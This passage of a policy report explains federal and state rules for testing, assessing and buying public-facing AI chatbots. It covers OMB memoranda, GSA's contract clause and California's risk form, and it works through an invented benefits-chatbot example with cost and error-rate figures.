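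I think OMB could have dropped several duties without much loss of safety, but it should have kept the requirements for realistic test conditions and for a reviewer who sees the results. Neither takes much paperwork. Without them, an agency can comply by running a test whose questions are nothing like those its residents will ask.

### What neither memorandum specifies

OMB did not set a minimum number of test questions or an acceptable failure rate in either 2024 or 2025. An agency that asks 20 questions therefore complies as fully as one that asks 5,000, and a chatbot that harms one user in 50 can fail federally required testing only if the agency has set its own pass mark.

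The rules also set no scale for the severity of errors. One wrong answer might cost a claimant the bus fare to a closed office, while another might cost her four months of unemployment payments. An agency may weigh these errors equally, or it may decide that a single error of the worse kind should stop the launch.

Neither text requires the agency to red-team its own finished chatbot, though the 2024 memorandum encouraged agencies to ask suppliers for red-team results. Neither text requires an agency to publish its test results or impact assessment.

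In the yearly inventory, OMB asks agencies nine questions about risk management for each deployed high-impact use. Seven are multiple choice, including "Has pre-deployment testing been conducted for this AI use case?" The only question that allows a written answer is about potential impacts and how the agency identified them. Elsewhere in the form, OMB asks for a description of any data used to evaluate the model. The public might therefore learn what kind of questions an agency used to test a chatbot, but not how many the chatbot got wrong.

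OMB could have told each agency to set its own maximum failure rate in advance and explain the choice. A single limit for all agencies would be a poor fit, because a failure rate that is tolerable for a chatbot about national park permits would be alarming in one about insulin.

### How agencies fill in the detail

Agencies had 180 days to publish plans for complying with M-25-21. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 of these plans, which differed widely in how they handled high-impact AI. The Energy Department, for instance, had a working group and a checklist, while the Securities and Exchange Commission still planned to develop a waiver process.

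The Department of Labor's *Compliance Plan Office of Management and Budget Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) describes one of the fuller procedures. The chief AI officer's staff analyze each proposed use with the requesting office. They take their findings to the department's civil rights, privacy, disability, procurement and legal offices, among others, and record the result on an Impact Assessment Form. The department does not authorize a use unless the staff and the requesting office agree, and both must sign for a high-impact use.

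Labor also addresses a conflict of interest that OMB's text leaves unresolved. The chief AI officer's staff sometimes build tools, and in those cases the department promises an audit by an outside party, while OMB requires only a reviewer inside the agency. However, the plan sets no pass mark or minimum number of tests. The department stores completed assessments in a secure repository. By April 2026, according to FedScoop, Labor had classed only one use as high-impact, a tool that removes personal information, so the procedure had hardly been used on chatbots.

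The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination, has a shorter plan that is stricter in one respect. Its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) requires staff who want to use an AI tool to send the agency's AI board a summary of testing, along with a business case, vendor documents and customer references. The form requires a detailed impact assessment only for high-impact uses, but it does not limit the testing summary in this way. A chatbot that falls outside OMB's definition of high-impact would therefore still need some testing. The board meets every two weeks and can approve a request, reject it with reasons or ask for more information. The EEOC does not intend to grant waivers, and it will not launch a high-impact use that cannot meet the minimum practices.

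When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* in September 2025, it was still writing its generative AI policy and had yet to develop its waiver procedure and its metrics for high-impact uses. HHS promised to publish its evaluations of AI uses, which OMB does not require. It also promised to discard "burdensome and unmandated directives", so it may soon abandon the practices OMB dropped.

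For ongoing compliance, HHS relies on its authorization process for information systems, the approval every federal system needs before it can operate. That process focuses heavily on security and privacy controls. A benefits chatbot with excellent encryption could pass even if it gave applicants last year's income limits. OMB treats accepting AI risk as separate from authorizing a system, so HHS would need to add questions about the quality of the chatbot's answers.

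Agencies' generative AI policies are less likely to contain testing rules. OMB told agencies to write these policies by the end of 2025, and they often cover what employees may do. Under Department of Labor guidelines, for example, staff should use the department's private assistant, keep personal information out of it, verify what it produces and report accidental leaks. This is good advice for an employee who can check a draft letter before sending it, but nobody at the agency checks a public chatbot's answer before a resident reads it.

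### The shared testing service

Agencies can also get help from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for the government. Its USAi platform lets federal employees try models from several companies. GSA presents it as a way to find solutions before deciding what to buy. More than 25 agencies were using USAi in June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026).

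In *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced further support from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which measures the capabilities and security of leading models. MeriTalk reports that CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for USAi and carry out hands-on testing. The General Services Administration (GSA) hopes this will lead to clearer and more consistent tests before agencies use AI in real settings.

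A small agency with no evaluation staff could save months this way. It could learn, for instance, that one model follows instructions in Spanish much better than another. But the agency still has to test the chatbot it has assembled, because a shared benchmark will not contain the agency's own pages, system prompt or deadlines.

### National security testing is a separate process

The government also examines some of the most advanced models before companies release them commercially. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare described in October. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the process remained confidential.

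The concern there is how a new model could affect national security, such as by helping someone attack a computer network. The developer submits the model, possibly before any agency chatbot exists. Under M-25-21, the agency instead tests a particular use, which may involve a model that has been on sale for a year. A model could satisfy the government's security experts and still tell a laid-off worker the wrong filing date. Citing such a review in an impact assessment provides some information about the model but does not meet OMB's testing requirement.

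### A worked assessment for the benefits chatbot

Suppose a federal department has decided to treat the benefits chatbot as high-impact. The table gives two versions of its impact assessment. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Thin entry | Thorough entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and benefit | "The chatbot will improve customer experience and reduce call volume." | The chatbot answers questions about unemployment payments, food assistance and health insurance. It decides no claims. The department expects 100,000 fewer calls a year and a fall in the average wait from 40 minutes to 25. |
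| Data and model capability | "A leading vendor trained the model on a large and varied body of text." | The vendor described its training data only in general terms. The index holds 1,400 official pages, after staff removed 37 with old income limits. Caseworkers marked answers to 2,000 questions from the call log and found six harmful ones. After repairs, they found one in 2,000 fresh questions. The log includes claimants' ages and disabilities, so the department will not publish it. |
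| Potential impacts | "Responses may contain inaccuracies. A disclaimer addresses this risk." | At one in 2,000, about 500 of the year's 1,000,000 answers would be harmful, though one failure is too few for a reliable estimate. The worst answer told a worker to file only after her severance pay ended. The chatbot now shows the official text whenever someone asks about a deadline. Without a chatbot, one caller in five hangs up before reaching anyone. |
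| Reassessment | "Annually." | Staff repeat the tests every six months, and before any change to the model, the system prompt or the income limits goes live. |
| Costs | "Savings will exceed costs." | The service costs $450,000 a year, including $60,000 for testing and review. At $8 a call, it should save $800,000. |
| Independent review | "The IT office reviewed this assessment and has no concerns." | An analyst from the appeals office, who did not work on the chatbot, read the assessment and 200 marked answers. She objects that the call log leaves out people who never got through. The team has not solved this. |
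| Risk acceptance | "Approved. Program manager." | The deputy director has read the objection and accepts the remaining risk for six months. She will switch the chatbot off if the next round finds more than three harmful answers in 2,000. |

OMB could fault the thin version for omitting the cost figures and any description of the data used in testing. Its other entries would be harder to reject, and the department could answer "yes" in the inventory based on either version. Someone could discover an error in the thorough version's claims about the 37 old pages or the 40-minute wait, but the thin entries contain almost nothing that could turn out to be false.

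Three of the most useful entries in the thorough version go beyond what OMB requires: the estimate of 500 harmful answers, the reviewer's check of marked answers and the threshold for switching the system off. They are not especially expensive. If a caseworker needs three minutes to mark an answer, the two rounds of 2,000 questions take 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time.

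## What vendors must disclose to federal agencies

A department with a high-impact chatbot must describe the model's training data and capability in its impact assessment. The company that trained the model holds most of that information and has no general duty to share it, so the department has to ask for it in the solicitation (the document that invites companies to bid) and then write the answers into the contract. The department has much more leverage while several vendors are competing for the contract than it will have a year after launch.

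The disclosure rules also cover chatbots that are exempt from the testing rules. Outside national security systems, M-26-04 applies to any large language model an agency procures, regardless of how the agency plans to use it. A department that decides its benefits chatbot is not high-impact can skip the tests, but it must still request the required information from the vendor.

### From advice to contract terms

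In M-24-10, OMB offered only "recommendations" on procurement. For generative AI, it encouraged, but did not require, agencies to write contracts that made vendors provide test results, including red-team results, on risks such as misleading or unsafe output.

OMB added firmer rules six months later in M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024). The memorandum gave agencies until 1 November 2024 to find their contracts for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI, and until 1 December to bring those contracts into compliance. For other AI contracts, the rules applied to solicitations issued at least 180 days later, from 23 March 2025. OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-22 eleven days after that date, so few vendors, if any, can have bid for and won such a contract under the 2024 rules.

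M-25-22 covers solicitations issued from about October 2025. A contract for high-impact AI must contain the terms the agency needs to carry out the minimum practices in M-25-21. Vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies also need terms that let them monitor and evaluate the system during the contract and that require the vendor to notify them before adding new AI features.

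Those terms give an agency rights over a system it has bought, but they don't list the documents a bidder must produce. OMB provided such a list eight months later in M-26-04.

### What every solicitation must request

M-26-04 carries out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to respond truthfully to requests for facts or analysis, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

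The other principle, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

OMB tells agencies to obtain enough information to decide whether a model meets both principles. Every solicitation for a language model must request at least four items:

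| Item | What OMB has in mind | Use to the benefits chatbot's buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | The developer's account of appropriate and inappropriate uses | Shows whether the developer allows advice on eligibility |
| Model, system or data card | A summary that often covers training, known risks, safeguards and benchmark scores | Gives a general picture of the model's strengths and weaknesses |
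| End user resources | Tutorials, developer guides and similar help | Helps staff write the system prompt and connect official pages |
| Feedback mechanism | An inbox, a named contact or something similar | Gives staff somewhere to report a false answer |

These disclosure requirements are easy to meet. A large developer has probably already written most of the documents for its commercial customers, and a vendor could answer much of the request with a few links. OMB also accepts any one of the three kinds of card.

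The feedback mechanism is for outputs that violate the two principles. Wrong benefits advice would seem to qualify, since someone who asks for the income limit and gets the wrong figure has received a false answer to a factual question. But if the department left last year's page in the index, the vendor could reasonably object that the model summarized the supplied page correctly, and that OMB's principles cover models, not the pages an agency attaches to them.

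Agencies also had to set up their own reporting process by 11 March 2026, but OMB described it as being for "agency users", which seems to mean employees. A resident who receives a false answer may have to rely on the separate feedback channel in M-25-21, which applies only to high-impact AI and only "where appropriate".

### The optional questions

An agency may decide that it needs more than the four basic items. OMB suggests these further requests:

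- steps in training that affect factual accuracy, the vendor's system prompts, the kinds of output its filters block, and its use of red-teaming against bias
- any training or development outside the United States, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator
- the results and methods of bias tests, and scores for helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on both ambiguous and straightforward questions
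- controls the agency can use, such as adjustable instructions, tools for comparing models, and features that make a model cite its sources
- prompts, filters or further training added by a vendor that did not develop the model

OMB adds in a footnote that agencies may find they need extra documentation for public-facing models. This gives the benefits department a good reason to request that documentation but does not require it to do so.

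A model's scores on ambiguous questions would probably help agencies most. People rarely give a benefits office all the facts at once. Someone who types "I got laid off, can I get food stamps?" has left out her income, household and state. A model that prompts her for these details is much safer than one that answers without them, and an overall accuracy score might not show the difference.

When America.gov stopped answering a question about the 2020 election, outsiders could not tell whether anyone had changed its system prompts. A department that keeps the vendor's system prompt on file, along with its own, can at least work out which one changed.

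Red-teaming has become a weaker contract term since 2024. M-24-10 encouraged agencies to demand results, whereas M-26-04 suggests asking about the vendor's "use of red teaming" to protect against bias. A vendor could answer that it red-teams every quarter without disclosing what it found. OMB also wants optional requests to focus on matters directly relevant to the two principles. Dangerous health advice fits fairly easily under truth-seeking, but leaks of claimants' personal data hardly fit either principle. The department would do better to rely on M-25-22 and the minimum practices for leaks.

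A useful contract term on red-teaming would require the vendor to state which version its testers attacked, whether the filters were on, what the testers tried to obtain, how many attempts succeeded and which faults remain. Red-teamers, unlike most residents, choose the inputs most likely to cause trouble, so 40 successes in 8,000 attempts would not mean that one resident in 200 will get a harmful answer.

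OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. A benefits office loses little without the weights, because nobody can use them to check whether the model gives the correct filing deadline. If the weights were disclosed, the vendor would also have to trust the office to keep its most valuable property secret.

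### Making the answers count

OMB allows agencies to use the disclosures to compare bids only if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. For example, a department that wants to favor the model with the best Spanish scores must include Spanish performance as a factor in the solicitation, before it sees any scores.

Marking contract terms as material to payment helps an agency end its contract with a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. It may also expose a dishonest vendor to the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue contractors for knowingly making false statements that matter to payment. Neither remedy helps much against a vendor that honestly discloses a weak model, so the agency has to notice the weakness itself and buy something else.

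Agencies should add the new terms to contracts that predate M-26-04 where practicable, at the latest before they extend the contract. Agencies that use a model under a free, open-source license do not have to apply the requirements, but OMB expects them to examine the model before use. An agency that develops its own model must consider whether to apply the requirements, and OMB expects comparable documentation.

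If M-26-04 expires on schedule in December 2027, agencies would no longer have to include its required terms in new contracts, but those in signed contracts would presumably remain.

### GSA's standard clause

OMB leaves each agency to write its own terms, but GSA, which runs many of the contracts other agencies buy from, has written a standard clause, 552.239-7001. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was an early draft of the clause. GSA published a revised draft limited to large language models in June 2026 and issued the final text at the end of September.

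GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", which let it change its purchasing rules before completing a formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it in new contracts from 19 October. They can choose whether to add it to existing contracts.

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists chatbots among the covered products. The clause applies where the language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into it or comes out of it. The benefits chatbot is almost certainly covered if the department buys it through GSA. A department that runs its own procurement may not have to use the clause. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, expected the June version to apply across GSA's governmentwide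 contracts.

The clause sets these time limits:

| Event | What the contractor owes the agency | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A material violation of the clause | Notice to the contracting officer | Within 72 hours |
| A material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less accurate | Notice of the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the harm found | Within 7 calendar days of identifying it |
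| Replacement of a major version | Reasonable efforts to provide the old and new models side by side, with documentation | At least 30 calendar days |
| Replacement of a minor version | The same | At least 15 calendar days |
| Another company retires the model | Notice, and best efforts to provide the successor once it is available | Within 5 business days of hearing about it |

Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the seven-day limit is a deadline for reporting a change the vendor has already identified, so the agency may get no advance warning. The benefits chatbot gives about 19,000 answers a week. If a change raised its rate of harmful answers from one in 2,000 to one in 500, about 38 people could get one before the notice was due, compared with about ten in a normal week.

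A fault present since launch may not trigger the seven-day notice, because nothing has changed. Suppose the chatbot has always told workers to wait until their severance pay runs out before filing. The vendor would have to report this within 72 hours if it amounted to a material violation, but a violation is hard to establish when the vendor's main duty is to make "reasonable efforts" at accuracy.

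The periods for comparing an old model with a new one are longer, though still tight for a small office. One caseworker who spends three minutes on each answer needs 100 hours to mark 2,000. That is feasible in 30 calendar days but not in 15, which contain only about 80 working hours, so the department would then need a second caseworker or fewer questions. It should also have the questions ready beforehand. Zava remarks that an evaluation window is of little use to a buyer without its own set of tests.

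### The right to test the real system

The most valuable term for the benefits chatbot may be the government's right to run its own automated benchmarks on the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for users. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces for this. Staff can therefore test the version residents will use, including the agency's pages, instructions and filters.

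The government may assess bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the June draft as allowing unannounced assessments with undisclosed benchmarks. Keeping the benchmarks secret prevents vendors from training their models on the test questions.

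Agencies can also request documentation and testing methods related to OMB's two principles. For agentic systems, the contractor must provide a summary of recorded intermediate steps, including the sources the system retrieved. Staff need this record to trace the cause of a wrong answer, but GSA requires it only to the extent that the system performs and records those steps. A chatbot that only answers questions may not count as agentic, so the benefits department should ask for retrieval logs separately.

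If the model does poorly in the tests, the government can suspend its use "at any time". The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had satisfactorily fixed the performance problems. If the government ends the contract for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs cannot exceed 25 percent of the affected order.

### Reactions to the clause

Vendors had objected to several parts of the drafts. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, 2026), written for companies that sell commercial products to the government, argued that the June text departed from commercial practice and did not make clear when it applied. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the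 "unbiased AI principles" among the companies' main complaints.

GSA conceded much of this in the final clause, which does not cover AI that contractors use only internally unless a contracting officer decides otherwise. GSA also removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and most mentions of the unbiased AI principles. It replaced them with a duty to make reasonable efforts to design, train and configure a model that prioritizes accuracy and acknowledges uncertainty.

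*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports mixed reactions to the revised clause. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah". She considered the old requirement unworkable, both technically and as a contract term. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also welcomed the change but thought an official could still use the accuracy language to put political pressure on a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried that different people could interpret the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" very differently. Although the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw many improvements, it warned that parts of the clause could still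 keep companies out of government work.

The critics of the political language have a good point, and it matters for a benefits office. A vendor that fears being accused of ideology may train its model to avoid any sensitive subject, including immigration status, which affects who can get food assistance. An eligible family could then lose its benefits because of an evasive answer. But "reasonable efforts" is a lenient standard for accuracy, because a vendor can meet it and still supply a chatbot that is wrong too often to launch.

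The executive order and M-26-04 remain in force, so GSA could not drop the subject entirely. A department that relies on the new clause may still have to add its own terms on ideological neutrality.

### When the seller did not build the model

Suppose the benefits department buys its chatbot from a reseller. An integrator wrote the software that retrieves official pages, a cloud company hosts the model, and a developer trained it. The department asks the reseller how often the model invents a deadline. The reseller has never measured this. The integrator may have tried a few hundred questions. The developer has run thousands of tests but has never seen the department's pages.

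OMB acknowledges in M-26-04 that firms closer to the original developer generally have more information, and that what a reseller can provide depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate. OMB tells agencies to take this into account, but that doesn't give the reseller any more information. The memo's optional question about changes made by intermediaries is more useful, because the integrator at least knows what prompts and filters it added.

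GSA makes the prime contractor, the company that signs the contract, responsible for carrying out the clause. The contractor must use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors and pass the clause's duties down to them. According to Holland & Knight, the June draft also applied these duties to developers who might not be party to the contract. Over the summer, Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The final version applies the duties only to subcontractors that handle government data.

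That rule makes sense for privacy, because a company that never receives claimants' questions cannot leak them. It works less well for disclosure. If the integrator runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer handles no government data and owes the department nothing under the clause, though it knows the most about how the model behaves. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, had called the June draft's duties unworkable for developers of such open-weight models. It was probably right, since a developer that gives its model away has no contract with most of its users and may not know who they are.

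The department can still protect itself by asking every bidder for the developer's documents, a list of everything the bidder added, and the results of tests on the finished chatbot. If a bidder cannot get the developer's documents, the department can choose another model. A bidder that cannot provide the list or the test results does not know its own product well.

### What a system card would tell the benefits department

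The developer's system card is the document most likely to reach an agency through a long chain of sellers, because the developer writes it once for all customers. Suppose the card for the benefits chatbot's model reports the following invented results. The training data ends in January 2026. The model answers 96 percent of a standard set of factual questions correctly in English and 91 percent in Spanish. It makes a serious mistake in one of every 2,000 document summaries. Red-teamers tried to get the model to give instructions for weapons and computer attacks, and checked how it responds to users who mention suicide.

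Federal income limits for food assistance normally change every October, so the model cannot have learned the newest ones in training and must get them from official pages. The gap between English and Spanish is a reason for the department to include many more Spanish questions in its own tests. The work on suicide also matters, because some people who have just lost their jobs will mention suicide. Staff should make sure the agency's filter does not block the model's reply.

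The card cannot show whether the chatbot gives the right filing deadline in Ohio, because the developer never tested the department's pages, instructions or filter. The developer's red team also had little reason to pose as a claimant's landlord, since most of the developer's customers do not hold benefits records. State procurement forms and the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet for local governments cover the product being sold more directly, but vendors can't report tests that nobody has run.

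The missing parts can cause more harmful answers than the model does. If the card's figure of one serious mistake in 2,000 summaries is accurate and every such mistake is harmful, the model causes 500 harmful answers among the chatbot's 1,000,000 a year. If retrieval also fetches an outdated page for one question in 200, and one in five of those questions gets a harmful answer as a result, that adds 1,000 harmful answers that the developer could not have predicted.

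If a competing vendor offered a model that makes half as many mistakes, switching to it would reduce the total only from 1,500 harmful answers to 1,250, though the department would expect the total to halve based on the two system cards. Removing the outdated pages would reduce it to 500 without changing the model.

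## What state orders and laws require

OMB's memoranda do not bind states, so a state benefits office can launch a chatbot without completing any of the federal minimum practices. The office answers to its governor, its legislature and usually a central technology department. In California, it must assess the risk before awarding a contract and keep early trials away from the public. Some other states require little more than listing the system in an inventory or telling users that an AI is answering.

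### How California built its rules

The State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023), which Governor Gavin Newsom issued in September, mostly sets deadlines. State departments had to produce purchasing guidelines by January 2024, test environments by March, guidelines on vulnerable communities by July and new contract terms by January 2025. Departments under the governor also had 60 days to list their high-risk uses of generative AI. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a resident who loses money because of a chatbot cannot sue under it.

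The California Department of Technology's *GenAI Guidelines* (2024) came out in March as interim guidance, with a trial period for a new risk assessment. *GenAI and Public Sector Procurement in California* (2024), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists adequate testing of models before procurement among the recommended steps.

The binding version of California's rules is in the State Administrative Manual, the rulebook for state departments. The State of California's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy* covers generative AI that a state body buys or develops, although several chapters apply only to departments under the governor. One chapter, the California Department of General Services' *Acceptable Use of GenAI*, was revised in February 2026.

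For a department that wants to launch a chatbot, the main steps are these:

| Step | Status | Who acts or signs |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the state that a bid includes generative AI | Required | The bidder |
| Run any proof of concept in an approved test environment | Required | The department |
| Complete part 1 of the risk form | Required before the contract award | The department's chief information officer and information security officer sign |
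| Complete part 2 of the risk form | Required if the risk is moderate or high | The information officer and security officer of the parent agency sign |
| Consult the Department of Technology | Required before the award if the risk is moderate or high | The department |
| Complete a privacy assessment | Required | The department |
| Write a test plan with hostile prompts | Recommended | Nobody in particular |
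| Tell users that an AI is answering and how to reach a person | Required | The department |

All four signatures come from technology and security officials or people in equivalent posts. The chief information officer must also confirm that the labor relations officer has received the form. The form doesn't have to be signed by anyone who runs the benefits program or by a caseworker who would recognize a wrong filing deadline. Under M-25-21, by contrast, OMB prefers that the official who accepts the risk also be accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve.

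### How the risk form treats a chatbot

The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) sorts systems into low, moderate and high risk. Officials rate the system's use, its data and the damage a security breach could cause, and the highest of the three ratings sets the system's risk level. The department gives resident-facing chatbots as an example of moderate risk. A chatbot that processes confidential or personal information is high-risk, and a benefits chatbot could easily reach that level once people enter their names and medical conditions.

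The difference matters less than it might seem, because both levels trigger part 2 of the form and the consultation. The more important result is that California covers a chatbot that only gives information. A federal department could argue that such a chatbot is not a principal basis for any decision and skip the tests. A California department has no such argument, since facing the public is enough. (There is a shorter form, the California Department of Technology's *GenAI Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025), but a public chatbot doesn't qualify for it.)

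The security rating is a poor measure of what usually goes wrong with a chatbot. It comes from FIPS 199, a federal standard that rates the harm if someone leaks, alters or blocks information. "Integrity", for example, concerns unauthorized modification or destruction. Neither happens when a chatbot invents a filing deadline, so an official could in good faith rate its security risk as low. The chatbot reaches moderate because of its ratings for use and data.

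The form first addresses wrong answers in part 2, where officials must explain how they will identify and mitigate hallucinations, how someone can correct or appeal an error, and how they will check that the risk level has not changed. An official can answer these questions in a sentence or two without having run a test. The completed form is confidential and may be exempt from public records requests, so residents may never see the answers.

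Part 2 also lists mandatory safeguards, including one that is very hard for a public chatbot to meet. The system's workflow must include human verification of the output's accuracy, which the department defines as people reviewing the output "before it is used or implemented". If the benefits chatbot belonged to California and gave 1,000,000 answers a year, checking each one for three minutes would take caseworkers 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working full time. Residents would also have to wait for each reply to be checked.

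Officials can tick "N/A" on the form, though the instructions above the list say that all safeguards must be met. One of the form's sample safeguards, a curated set of validated responses to frequently asked questions, is a better approach. Caseworkers would need to approve each response only once, though they would still not have checked the answers to unusual questions.

Red-teaming appears only among the samples. For public-facing tools, the California Department of Technology suggests a test plan with a range of "crafty prompts" to draw out unintended responses. It offers this as a remedy for the risk that users' inputs will train the underlying model. The test fits that risk poorly, because a chatbot can reveal a claimant's details in response to a clever prompt even if it never learns from its users. The samples also include representative test cases for different demographic groups,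 which are close to the disparity test that OMB dropped in 2025. Departments must tailor their safeguards to the product, but they can omit both kinds of test.

### Trying the tool in a sandbox

Departments under the governor must host every generative AI proof of concept in a sandbox that the Department of Technology has approved. A sandbox is a test environment cut off from the state's real systems. A minimum viable product (a first version with only basic features) can run in a production environment, but staff must still test it in a separate environment.

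California's policy is more specific than M-25-21 about the purpose of these trials. Staff must validate the system's performance, accuracy and relevance, and check that its outputs meet the desired quality. They must also address bias, hallucination, bad actors and poor data. However, each department decides what "desired quality" means and how many questions to ask in a trial, as federal agencies do.

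Only public data may go into a proof of concept. This protects claimants, but it also makes the test less realistic. The call center's log contains too much personal information to use at this stage, so staff would have to write their own questions, and people who know the rules tend to ask clearer questions than people who have just lost their jobs. For the first working version, the policy allows data supplied by the state once staff have screened out sensitive details. This stage is probably the best time for a large test with real questions.

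The Department of Technology built isolated sandboxes that any state body could use and paid each vendor $1 per proof of concept, according to *CA State CIO Special Recognition* (2024), an award entry published by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers. At that price, a department can reject a weak product without justifying money already spent. But the vendor bears nearly the whole cost of the trial, which may suit large companies better than small ones.

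The policy also has a gap, because its testing duties apply "as part of the POC and MVP" and a department that buys a finished chatbot might say it is running neither. The department would still have to complete the risk form, the privacy assessment and the consultation, and the state's general rules for technology projects may lead to a test anyway. But a plain rule that every public chatbot must be tested in its finished form before launch would be harder to avoid.

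Individual departments can add their own rules. For example, the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* requires evaluating models for bias during sandbox testing.

### What vendors must tell California

The California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) abolished the standard state factsheet about generative AI that vendors previously had to fill in. Bidders must now notify the state in writing if they will deliver generative AI, or use it in a way that materially affects a state system, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract. The state may disqualify a bidder that fails to do so. It may also reject a bid whose risk it considers unacceptable, or add special contract terms.

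A department learns from this notice that a product contains generative AI, but not how well it works. For moderate- and high-risk systems, the department must also require incident reports and logs, and make sure the vendor documents the system's development, training and operation, including where the data came from and which existing models it uses. The policy does not list test results among these documents, so the benefits office would have to ask for them itself.

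At least one department, the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation, kept its own factsheet. Its *GenAI Reporting and Factsheet* (2025) has vendors describe what work the AI will support and how people will use it. Missing information may disqualify the bidder or void the contract, but a vendor can answer these questions by describing the product, without providing evidence that it is accurate.

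### What the 2024 statute added

The California Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024), or SB 896, has a narrower effect on chatbots than its title suggests. A department that uses generative AI to communicate with people about services or benefits must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human employee. In the California Office of the Governor's *SB 896 Signing Message* (2024), Newsom summarized the act as requiring departments to update reports called for in his 2023 order.

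An earlier version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act*, would have required a risk evaluation before a state agency adopted an automated decision-making system. The legislature's summary of the final bill includes no such requirement. Even the earlier version might not have covered the benefits chatbot, because it makes no decisions.

A California statute requires the notice to users, but the state's sandbox tests and risk form depend mainly on administrative policy. Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor could weaken the tests without the legislature's approval, but would need a new law to remove the notice.

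### The orders of 2026

Newsom addressed procurement again in March with the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which gave two departments 120 days, until late July, to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. Vendors would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. The list does not include false benefits advice, though it is not exhaustive. The order requires only recommendations, so it did not itself require vendors to certify anything. It also does not direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts, according to *Executive Order N-5-26*, an alert from the law firm Akin Gump.

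The same order gave officials 120 days to develop a pilot that would guide Californians to services by life event, such as finding a job or recovering from a disaster. Ask CA, which opened in September, fits that description. The order set no special tests for the pilot, so the ordinary policy would apply.

Newsom's next order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), deals with the companies that develop the most advanced models and adds no testing duty for state chatbots. It directs a state agency to publish application requirements by May 2027 for independent organizations that will review AI systems for safety risks. A department might eventually hire one to examine its chatbot, but it doesn't have to.

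### How five other states compare

Governors can easily revoke executive orders, and Virginia and New Jersey both got new governors in January 2026. The five states compared with California here have statutes, which stay in force until a legislature changes them: Connecticut's Public Act 23-16 (2023), Kentucky's Senate Bill 4 (2025), Maryland's Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (2024), Texas's Senate Bill 1964 (2025) and Vermont's Act 132 (2022).

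In the table, "silent" means that the statute itself does not include the duty. Most of these laws require a central department to write detailed policies, which may add it. The California row combines the state's statute, policy and risk form.

| State | What triggers the duty | Testing | Red-teaming | Impact assessment | Vendor disclosure | Publication | Consequence of non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
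| California | Buying or developing generative AI | Required for proofs of concept and first versions | Recommended | Required, as a risk form | Required | AI notice required; risk form confidential | State may disqualify a bidder that hides generative AI |
| Connecticut | Implementing any AI system | Silent | Silent | Required, on discrimination | Silent | Inventory required | Agency may not implement the system |
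| Kentucky | Using generative or high-risk AI | Silent | Silent | Silent, but a central approval process is required | Model documentation required | AI notice required | Silent |
| Maryland | Mainly high-risk AI | Silent | Silent | Required | Silent | Inventory required | Agency may not deploy a new system that breaks state policy |
| Texas | AI that makes or controls a consequential decision | Required, as documented performance measures | Silent | Required | Vendor risk management required | AI notice required for public-facing systems | Enforcement against vendors |
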